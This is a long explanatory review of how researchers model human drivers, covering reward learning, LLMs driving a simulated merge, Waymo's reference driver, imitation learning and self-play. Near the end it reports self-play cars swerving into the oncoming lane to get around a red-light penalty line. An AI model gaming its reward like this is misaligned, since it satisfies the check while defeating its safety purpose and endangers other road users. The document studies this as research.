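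The same recordings led to different rewards under different assumptions. When levels were inferred from the data, the merging driver seemed to balance safety, comfort and progress, while the driver already in the lane seemed to care mostly about progress and comfort. When everyone was assumed to be at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. The only evidence for the first set of rewards is that they predict better and sound more plausible.

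Tian and colleagues find a low weight on safety plausible for drivers with right of way, because these drivers tend to leave safety to others. But a driver who is sure that the merging car will wait can drive on at full speed and still care a lot about avoiding collisions. The model's reward function and levels don't include right of way, so the confidence it gives a driver can easily show up as a low weight on safety.

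The method doesn't need to assume that everyone reasons equally deeply, but it still assumes that people reason in levels and that a driver stays at the same level throughout an encounter. Tian and colleagues themselves doubt that drivers stay at one level, because the traffic data showed short periods at the start of some merges when both drivers seemed to be competing for an advantage. The assumption that people reason in levels is also open to question, since Siebinga's model reproduced many features of human merging with drivers who do not reason about each other's goals. When Tian and colleagues tested their method on simulated drivers, it recovered the true rewards fairly well, but those drivers reasoned exactly as the method assumes.

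### Language models take the wheel

All these models took specialists a long time to build, and each covers only a few situations. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) instead had two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive in the same simplified merge, with no training on the human data. They wanted to find out whether such models could stand in for human drivers in simulated safety tests, not whether the models should control real cars.

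Two copies of the same model controlled the two cars. Once a second, each copy received a text description of the cars' speeds, distances and recent movements, along with instructions that included avoiding collisions and driving like a human. It replied with a decision to go first or yield, a short explanation, and a list of accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first second of each plan before a new plan replaced it. Each model drove 110 trials, ten for each of the 11 starting situations.

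| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a head start on going first | More likely | More likely | More likely, but a weaker effect |
| Effect of higher speed on going first | Less likely | No clear effect | More likely |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

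Both models also held the same acceleration for a while and then changed it, as people do. But planning several seconds at a time may encourage this, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers stopped showing Gemini its previous plan.

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but it crashed in a quarter of its trials, about nine times as often as people did. The average excludes trials that ended in a collision, so a safety tester who compared only average gaps would have missed the crashes and picked Gemini.

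People gave way more often when their car was faster, but neither model did. Removing either the model's previous plan or the request to choose between going first and yielding was enough to make o3 behave this way, but neither change had this effect on Gemini. Without the instruction to drive like a human, Gemini crashed in 8 of 55 trials (14.5%), compared with 28 of 110 (25.5%) with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

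Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Sensitivity to wording is a problem for this use regardless, because a tester would need human data from each new situation to know which wording to trust. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that language models are promising for traffic simulation but have not yet been validated as models of human drivers. The models' written explanations are also not evidence of people's reasons.

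### Driving near automated cars

Most of these models are based on recordings of people reacting to other people. But more and more of the cars on the road are automated, and people may treat those cars differently. *Beyond behavioural change*, an analysis of data from Lyft's automated cars, found that human drivers leave shorter gaps when they follow an automated car than when they follow a human-driven one. Three mechanisms contributed to the shorter gaps, and not all of them involve a change in people's behaviour, so the gaps don't necessarily show that people trust automated cars more or are less polite to them. Steady, uniform driving was important for reliably shorter gaps.

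In Siebinga's merging model, a steadier car ahead could have this effect on a following driver who has not changed. If the car ahead has been varying its acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, the main part of the driver's belief about its position two seconds from now has a standard deviation of about 0.85 metres. If the car has held its acceleration constant, that standard deviation is about 0.47 metres. At the same distance, the driver perceives less risk behind the steadier car and can therefore follow it more closely without exceeding the same risk threshold. A reward learner that did not model this belief would infer that the driver had become more reckless.

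*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment that separates the effect of a car's movements from the effect of drivers' expectations about it. Participants followed a car that looked either automated or human-driven and drove in either an automated or a human style. If people follow the automated style more closely whatever the car looks like, they are responding to its movements. If appearance alone changes how they follow, they are acting on expectations they already had.

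Shorter gaps don't necessarily mean more crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. This doesn't show that people keep their distance from Waymo's cars, because smooth braking also makes a car harder to hit. Waymo's cars may also differ from the ones in the Lyft data.

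People's expectations could also change as they learn how automated cars behave. If these cars nearly always give way at merges, other drivers will have less reason to brake, just as the right driver in Siebinga's experiment may have learned to leave the braking to the left driver. A car trained on recordings from before that change would overestimate how much other drivers cooperate. The same people would look more aggressive in later recordings, even if their preferences had not changed.

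## Waymo's reference driver and other models that build in human limits

In Siebinga's merging model, drivers keep to their plans until the risk of a collision passes a threshold. The idea that drivers keep risk acceptable instead of minimising it is much older. In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described a "field of safe travel", all the paths a car could take without hitting anything. Gerald Wilde later proposed that drivers aim for a constant level of risk, which implies they will speed up if engineers make a road safer. Ray Fuller proposed that they aim for a constant level of difficulty instead.

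A driver who aimed for a constant level of risk would always be correcting towards it, but real drivers drift within their lane. In the 1970s, Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala suggested that drivers correct only when the risk they perceive exceeds a personal threshold.

### A map of perceived risk

The driver's risk field, a model from 2020, turns the threshold theory into a calculation. The field is a map of the road ahead that represents where the driver believes the car might be over the next few seconds. Its values are highest near the car and fade with distance. The field gets longer as the car speeds up and wider as the driver turns the wheel, because people steer less precisely in a sharp turn. A second map gives every object a cost according to how dangerous it would be to hit. The perceived risk is then

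C = Σ (field × cost),

where the sum runs over a grid of points on the road.

Suppose a parked car has a cost of 100 and the field has a value of 0.3 at the car's position, so the perceived risk is 30. If the driver's threshold is 20, the driver looks for a steering angle that brings the risk down to 20, and slows down if there isn't one. The driver does not steer any further, even if leaving more room would be safer. While the risk is below the threshold, the driver follows the direction of the road and speeds up towards a desired speed.

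The model's developers set its parameters using one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track 20 times, ten normally and ten at a faster pace. They then compared the model with published studies of seven situations, including curves, parked cars and overtaking. Like real drivers, the simulated driver slowed down more for tighter curves, and it drove faster and wandered more in wider lanes. It moved over and kept up its speed when cars were parked along one side of the road, but slowed down when they were parked on both sides.

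The comparison covered the direction of each effect, not the exact paths, and some of the effects were close to assumptions. For example, the simulated driver cut corners because the developers let the field widen more on the outside of a bend than on the inside. It also made mistakes that people don't. After overtaking, it failed to return fully to its own lane because nothing in the other lane posed a risk at the time. At a junction, it sped up because it saw more open road.

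### What a threshold hides from a reward learner

Below the threshold, many actions are equally acceptable to the driver, so the driver's choice among them reveals little. Suppose a driver is equally content anywhere within 40 centimetres of the lane centre and never goes further out. A learner applies the noisily rational formula, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the centre. To match the spread of recorded positions, it has to infer that the driver favours the centre over the 40-centimetre mark by odds of about 4.5 to 1, although the driver is equally content with both. The learner will also treat 50 centimetres as only moderately worse than 40, although the driver would never accept it.

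Behaviour at the threshold is more informative but still ambiguous. A driver who slows down on a narrow road may be unwilling to take risks, or may have a wider field because they doubt their own steering. The developers suggest that their model could explain why people drive faster in a car that helps them stay in lane. This help narrows the field, so the same threshold allows a higher speed. Reward learning that left out the field would instead produce a lower estimate of how much these drivers care about safety.

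### From seeing a danger to acting on it

The risk field leaves out the time drivers need to notice a danger and respond, which can determine whether they crash. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, modelled this process in detail in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. Their study is the basis of ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

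Every 0.2 seconds, the simulated driver observes the other car, predicts where it may go and checks whether the current plan still looks good. The model includes human limits in each step.

The driver sees only how large the other car looks and how fast it appears to grow, not its distance or speed directly. Psychologists call this growth looming. If the car has width w, is at distance x and is getting closer at speed v, its visual angle is roughly w/x and grows at a rate of roughly wv/x². Schumann and colleagues took a detection threshold of 0.00215 radians per second from earlier research. For a car 1.72 metres wide, the lowest closing speed the driver can detect is therefore 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 25 metres, 3.1 at 50 metres and 12.5 at 100 metres. A driver far behind a braking car may not notice the gap closing for some time.

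The model predicts what the other car will do by simulating 75 possible futures, each with some random steering and acceleration. If it weighted these futures equally, it would be far too cautious, because any oncoming car could swerve across the road. The model therefore gives more weight to futures in which the other car follows the rules, for example by staying in its lane. Once the other car has broken a rule, the model stops assuming it will follow that rule and considers anything the car could physically do.

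The driver makes a completely new plan only after enough surprise has built up, through the same kind of evidence accumulation as in the left-turn models. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström point out in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) that surprise depends on the observer's expectations, so the same event can surprise two drivers to different degrees. Schumann and colleagues define surprise as the shortfall between the best possible score and the score the driver expects from the current plan, so an unexpected event that does not threaten the plan, such as a car ahead turning off the road, adds little surprise. With the published settings, a steady shortfall of 200,000 points triggers a new plan after 1 second, and one of 400,000 points after 0.6 seconds.

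A plan covers six seconds of steering, accelerating and braking. The driver generates 100 plans at random, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and continues for ten rounds. This search sometimes misses the best plan, which Schumann and colleagues intended, because people under time pressure cannot consider every option either. Any plan that switches between the accelerator and the brake must include 0.2 seconds for moving the foot.

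### Expected free energy

The driver picks the plan with the least expected free energy from those it considers. The term comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so that what they observe is unsurprising for a creature of their kind. For instance, a fish expects to be in water and acts to stay there.

The theory therefore represents preferences as probabilities. The probability p(o) is high for an observation o that suits the driver, such as moving at the desired speed, and very low for one like a collision. The expected free energy of a plan is

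G = −Σ (average of ln p(o) + expected information gain),

where the sum runs over the plan's 30 time steps and the average is over the imagined futures. The first term favours plans that lead to what the driver prefers. The second favours plans that will tell the driver more about the situation, such as moving to where one can see past a parked van.

In practice, ln p(o) is a reward function. The published settings imply the following costs for a single time step.

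| Situation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Driving 5 metres per second below the desired speed | 50 |
| Driving on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane | 1,000 |
| Braking at 5 metres per second squared | 1,250 |
| Having collided at a relative speed of 10 metres per second | 10,000 |
| Leaving the road | 15,000 |

The driver also dislikes following so closely that a one-second response would be too late if the car ahead braked hard.

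Removing the information term made hardly any difference in the emergencies that Schumann and colleagues tested. They accept that the model without it resembles an established robotics method for planning under uncertainty. Active inference provided the form of the driver's goals, but they chose the numbers in the table by trying a few values and keeping those that made the simulated driver behave like people.

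### Three emergencies

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 parameters by hand to fit human behaviour in two emergencies, then tested the model on a third without changing the values.

In the first emergency, the car ahead braked suddenly. In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, a total of 1.4 seconds. Over 896 runs, response times increased with the gap between the cars, much as they do in a meta-analysis of real drivers. The simulated driver also braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do.

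In the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The human data came from a simulator study at the University of Leeds, in which 21 or 22 people faced each of three versions. When the car cut across at a steep angle, most people escaped towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, most escaped towards the shoulder. When it headed straight for them, most crashed. The simulated driver showed the same pattern, crashing in 82.3% of runs in the head-on version and 6.3% when the car came only partly across. Its typical response times were also close to the human times of about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, although it tended to steer at least half a second late when the car came only partly across.

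In the third emergency, a car at a junction turns right into the driver's path without giving way. For this test, Schumann and colleagues used a Canadian simulator study with 52 participants. They counted only each person's first encounter, because people began to anticipate the later ones. The participants usually avoided a car that pulled out after waiting at the line, but often hit one that never stopped. The simulated driver did the same, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

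The junction result is the strongest evidence for the model, since the researchers had not adjusted the parameters to fit it. The test was not entirely independent, however, because they programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each emergency and added the driver's expectation that a turning car would give way for this one. The simulated driver's response times also varied less than people's, probably because a single set of parameters represented everyone.

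By comparison, a machine-learned prediction model did poorly in the oncoming-car emergency. Schumann and colleagues attribute this partly to its training data containing few such events.

### Why drivers who want to avoid a crash still crash

The researchers also removed the human limits one at a time, or relaxed them, while leaving the driver's preferences as they were.

| Change to the simulated driver | Main effect |
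|---|---|
| Replans at every step without waiting for surprise to build up | Responds much faster than people and never hits the turning car that doesn't stop |
| Predicts the other car's path without random variation | Avoids every collision with the oncoming and turning cars |
| No longer assumes that others follow the rules | Avoids nearly every collision at the junction |
| Considers ten times as many plans | Crashes in 51.6% of head-on runs instead of 82.3% |
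| Perceives distance and speed directly | Brakes sooner than people when the gap is long |
| Changes pedals instantly | Brakes about 0.2 seconds sooner |

Faster responses did not always help. Without the build-up of surprise, the simulated driver braked as soon as the oncoming car came partly into its lane, then stopped in that car's path and could no longer steer out of the way. Predicting a single path worked well only because the oncoming car happened to keep going. If it had returned to its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a collision.

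These results suggest that rewards inferred from behaviour in emergencies can be misleading. The driver who crashed in 82.3% of head-on runs and the one who crashed in 51.6% disliked collisions equally, but a learner that ignored their limits would probably infer that the first driver cared less about safety.

Schumann and colleagues wrote the preferences themselves rather than inferring them, so their work shows how much of people's behaviour human limits can explain once the goals are given. Inferring goals from behaviour would run into the same difficulty as with β, because doubling every penalty and halving the rate at which surprise builds up would leave the simulated driver's behaviour almost unchanged.

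### Practising under human limits

Computational rationality also combines goals with human limits. It treats behaviour as roughly the best a person can do with imperfect eyesight, attention and control of their body. Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), applied it to people crossing the road.

Wang's simulated people learn in advance how to act in emergencies, through reinforcement learning, instead of searching for a new plan each time. The researcher writes a reward function and builds human limits into the world where the simulated person practises. For example, the person receives a noisy view of an approaching car instead of its true distance. After much practice, the person behaves about as well as the limits allow. The researcher then adjusts the limits until this behaviour resembles that of real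 people.

Wang's first study examined why pedestrians' decisions to cross depend on a car's speed as well as on how many seconds away it is. This seems irrational, because the seconds determine whether they can get across. Wang's simulated pedestrian learned to behave in the same way when its eyesight was noisy. If two cars are both four seconds away and one is twice as fast, the faster one is twice as far away, so an equal error in its visual angle causes about four times the error in its estimated distance. Wang also tried giving the pedestrian perfect eyesight and a dislike of looming cars, but this left the share of gaps it accepted unchanged. Unlike noisy eyesight, the added preference did not explain the effect of speed.

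Later studies in the thesis added the effort of walking and then trained a pedestrian model and a driver model together. The two models learned to give way and to adjust their speed smoothly, much like people in recordings of real traffic.

In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) used the same approach to model drivers who look away from the road at a screen. While looking at the screen, the driver becomes less certain of the car's position, until looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the task. The simulated drivers looked at the screen for longer on straight roads than in curves, and for longer when the car helped with lane keeping. The model also predicted how speed, screen design and lane assistance affected real drivers' glances in two existing datasets. Jokinen and colleagues claim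 that people who use a screen while driving adapt their glances well to the conditions, not that using one is sensible.

This approach could improve reward learning. Wang notes that researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study near misses between pedestrians and vehicles, but they usually assume that everyone sees everything. That risks overestimating how precise and rational people are. But a researcher who can choose the limits freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. The method is more convincing when a limit comes from a separate experiment, as the looming threshold does in the collision model. Wang also cautions that some behaviour may come from habits, rules of thumb or social conventions rather than optimisation.

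### A careful and competent driver

Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for how a careful and competent human responds to a conflict. Engineers can simulate a conflict with the automated car, then with the reference driver, and compare the outcomes. The reference driver represents a standard rather than the average driver. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* interprets "careful" as recognising risks in time and "competent" as driving very well in critical situations. An unskilled driver would be a poor standard, but so would one careful enough to obstruct traffic. Somebody has to decide where the standard should lie between these two, since it can't be determined from recordings of traffic.

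Waymo's earlier reference driver was NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes it as an always attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population". Waymo designed it to exclude drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers from the comparison. NIEON models when such a driver would respond, whereas ReD also chooses between braking and swerving and can change course as the situation develops.

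Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared NIEON with Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but the software also left a lower injury risk than NIEON in all 16 cases. The researchers tested only how well each avoided a collision once in a conflict, not how well it avoided conflicts in the first place.

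Schumann and colleagues tuned the published version of ReD to behave like ordinary volunteers in a simulator, including their crashes. An automated car held to this standard could crash four times out of five in the head-on emergency and still meet it. That may be all one can reasonably expect of an attentive person, but it is not a goal for a car, which doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals. A benchmark should include human limits because they determine what a person could have done. An engineer who wants to learn a car's goals from drivers needs to model the same limits to keep them out of the learned goals.

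### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl had got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

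According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, starting to brake about a quarter of a second later than the car would be enough to explain the human's higher impact speed.

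The comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child came into view. He considers models like NIEON useful, but argues that they do not test whether a car should already have been more cautious. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

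The regulator, NHTSA (2026), recorded that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car had driven with appropriate caution. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

Waymo's figures roughly show how much the initial speed mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. For the Waymo car, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below about 15.9 mph. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended only about 40 feet away. For the modelled human, the amount was 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have stopped in time from any speed below about 9.6 mph. Waymo's car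 therefore did better than an attentive human at the same speed, but worse than one who had slowed to 9 mph because of the children. Neither threshold allows for the girl having moved further by the time a slower car arrived.

In its announcement of ReD, Waymo indirectly answers this kind of criticism by saying that, unlike models of last-second reactions, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. The model's preference for a safe following distance is a simple example, and an earlier model by Engström and others covered driving past obstacles that block the view. But all three published emergencies begin with another vehicle doing something dangerous. Schumann and colleagues also note that the model's simulated eyesight does not cover someone stepping into the road from the side, and that the model needs further work to handle several road users hidden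 from view. The published tests therefore provide little evidence about how ReD would have approached the queue in Santa Monica.

A broader standard would have to cover ordinary driving as well as emergencies. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, observe that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, and propose a framework for judging driving as a whole, including after cars are in service. To meet such a standard, ReD would need better perception and a decision about values. How much a driver should slow down beside a school depends on how much delay is worth accepting to reduce a small chance of hitting a child. Researchers could tune that trade-off to typical drivers, as they did with the penalties in the collision model, but if typical drivers pass schools too fast, the reference driver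 will too.

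## Copying recorded driving at scale

Unlike Waymo's reference driver, imitation learning does not depend on an explicit account of what a driver sees and wants. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the limits of this approach using more than 100,000 miles of human driving that Waymo had recorded in San Francisco.

Their simplest model used behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning, the technique that teaches a program to label photographs. The researchers cut the recordings into 6.4 million ten-second segments. At each moment, the input was the road layout, the traffic lights, the route and the movements of nearby vehicles, and the label was what the driver did. They sorted the possible actions into 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, and the model gave each combination a probability. Training maximises the average of

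log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the driver's action a in situation s. If the model gives 20% to the action the driver took, that moment scores −1.61. If training raises the probability to 60%, it scores −0.51.

The model never drives during this training. It learns only from situations that a person's driving led to, which causes problems once its own driving determines what happens next.

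### Small errors that grow

Suppose a car driven by a model trained to copy people drifts 20 centimetres to the right of where a person would be. People rarely let this happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the model's next action is less reliable. That action may take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell derived a limit on the damage in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Assume that the driver always does the same thing in a given situation, and that the model has a probability ε of doing something else at each step. Over a drive of H steps,

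J(driver) − J(model) ≲ min{H, εH²}.

J is the total reward, with at most 1 available per step, and ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". The loss can't exceed H, the most reward a whole drive can earn. The H² appears because a mistake at any step can spoil that step and all later ones, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or about εH²/2.

For example, a model that makes ten decisions a second and errs on one in a thousand could spoil up to 5 steps on average in a ten-second drive, and up to 20 in a twenty-second one. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

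This is a worst case, and a real car that drifts can usually steer back. But the 2020 paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the H² scaling without further assumptions, even if it can ask the driver questions while it learns.

Asking an expert questions does help under more favourable conditions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The model drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the engineer retrains the model with these answers added to its training data. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive. They tested the method on steering in a racing video game.

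According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger improves on plain copying when the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited loss of performance. A driver can recover this way from drifting 20 centimetres on an empty road, but not from pulling out in front of a lorry.

### Copying what accompanies an action

A model can also predict a driver's actions accurately for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It will do well on the recordings, including those held back for testing, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. But on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model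 may never start braking.

A model that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road ahead, but one that can see it may learn to rely on the dashboard instead. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that more information can therefore lead to worse driving.

Real driving models have similar problems, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two of the best known. In the inertia problem, a model given its own speed learns that stopped cars stay stopped, and doesn't pull away. In the copycat problem, a model given the recent past learns to repeat its last action. If a driver switches between braking and not braking every five seconds, and the model makes ten decisions a second, repeating the last action is right 98% of the time. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which are the moments that matter most.

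The same paper gives a robotics example in which the shortcut fits the demonstrations perfectly, so more data would not remove it. Researchers have found separate fixes for several of these failures but have not shown that any of them works for the others. DAgger is more general, but it takes a lot of an expert's time.

Some researchers attribute all of this to the shift in situations that makes small errors grow. The two problems are connected, since relying on the brake light does no harm until the model's own actions determine when the light comes on. The same confusion can also affect reward learning. *Causal Machine Learning* also describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons depended on misleading cues, even with many comparisons.

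### Adding a simple reward

Lu and colleagues tackled both problems by letting the model drive in simulation and combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Their model maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s),

where λ sets the weight on imitation. In familiar situations, both terms guide the model. In situations that the recordings don't cover, it has to rely mainly on the reward.

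The reward consists of two penalties. One begins when the car is within a metre of another vehicle and rises to 1 at contact. The other begins a metre inside the edge of the road and rises to 2 a metre beyond it. The reward has no term for comfort, progress or traffic rules, so the model has to learn these from the recordings. This avoids most of the difficulty that Knox and colleagues found in writing a complete reward function by hand.

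Most driving is uneventful, so the researchers also needed a way to find difficult scenes. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 scenes that people had labelled. It estimates how likely one of Waymo's planners is to crash, or nearly crash, if it drives the scene again in simulation. "Difficult" therefore means difficult for that planner, which may differ from what people find difficult.

The table shows results for models trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a ten-second drive in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

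| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all test scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, it did slightly worse than the better imitation method, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. It also travelled less distance than either imitation method. Some of its safety may come from driving more slowly, although the researchers found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making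 the car much less safe.

Reinforcement learning alone produced swerves and abrupt changes of speed. In one scene, the car slowed down at a junction and was hit from behind.

The types of failure help explain why the reward was useful. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitation method. The car clipped something while passing in 16 of the imitation failures and 8 of the combined method's. A path that scrapes a parked car may be only ten centimetres from one that doesn't, so the two get nearly the same imitation score, but only the first incurs the collision penalty.

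Other road users ran into the combined method's car in more cases (15 compared with 6). They were replayed recordings that couldn't react, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

Since 2022, some researchers have trained imitation models on far more recorded driving, while others have relied mainly on reinforcement learning and used few recordings or none.

### More recordings and larger models

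The strongest defence of imitation is that 100,000 miles is not much driving. A model trained on more driving makes fewer errors, and more of the situations it drifts into will resemble something in its training data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, used 5.6 million miles (447,000 hours) of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of eight road users at a time.

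The prediction error fell roughly as a power law with the amount of computation used in training. They then adapted the models to drive a car along a given route and tested them in 30-second simulations, where the number of failures followed a similar curve:

failures = K + aC^(−b).

C is the amount of computation, and K is the number of failures that remain however large C becomes. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same share of the remaining failures above K. The researchers caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for driving quality.

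The Waymo study is good evidence that bigger imitation models drive better. It qualifies the finding by Bouzidi and colleagues that more accurate predictions don't always improve driving, since they compared models of different designs and the Waymo study compared different sizes of one design.

A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or got significantly more or less far along the route than the human driver had. A car that slowed down more than the human driver beside a school could therefore fail for being careful. Larger models imitated better by this combined measure, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

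*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its behaviour-cloning model improved with more data at first but levelled off at about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Baniodeh and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 447,000 hours | About 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours |
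| What the researchers increased | Model size, data and computation together | Number of scenes |
| Scenes with traffic lights | Included | Left out, because of limits in the simulator |
| Effect on driving in simulation | Failures kept falling, towards a constant | Little improvement after about 20,000 scenes |

These results are compatible. Baniodeh and colleagues describe prediction error by the formula

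error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. If D grows while N stays the same, the error cannot fall below E + A/N^α. A model of fixed size should therefore level off eventually, and the 20,000 scenes are not a general limit on imitation.

Jeon and colleagues also tested what the models had learned by removing the other cars from test scenes, which should make driving easier. Instead, the models left the road more often and made less progress. Apparently they had been using the other cars as a cue for where to drive, much as a model might use the brake light. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data.

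The researchers then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from the network's internal activity where another car would be in one to four seconds. Before a collision, the cloned model showed a clear signal for the dangerous car only in the last second, too late to avoid it. When the researchers altered the network's internal prediction of another car's path, the model's planned path for its own car changed in 36 of 59 cases. The model can evidently use a good prediction but often doesn't make one in time. A model trained by reinforcement learning had the same weakness, though it crashed much less often.

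More data and larger models should reduce both kinds of error, but the model is still trained to reproduce recorded driving. If most recorded drivers exceed the speed limit, a model that copies them perfectly will too.

### Driving learned without human examples

In self-play, copies of the same model control all the cars in a simulated town and learn by trial and error. GIGAFLOW, the system described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), drove 1.6 billion kilometres this way without human data. It achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including one with replayed human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

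Self-play has the advantage of producing many dangerous situations, because the copies drive badly at first and each has to cope with the others' bad driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that many of these situations are extremely rare in human recordings, and extends self-play to models that drive from camera-like images. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own rewards and ways of moving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a model to a city where nobody has recorded any driving.

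Human knowledge still enters through the reward function. GIGAFLOW's reward function had nine terms, which its developers tuned individually. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia found that such details matter. They trained similar but much smaller models on a map of their city, and these scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard benchmark, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

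The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. In 16% of the inspected red-light violations, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to go around the line. The reward contained no term for giving way at stop lines, and hiding these lines from the model changed which car gave way in only one of 63 tests. When one car was on a main road and the other on a side road, the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. The cars never collided in these tests, but they shared the road differently from the way people in Tartu do.

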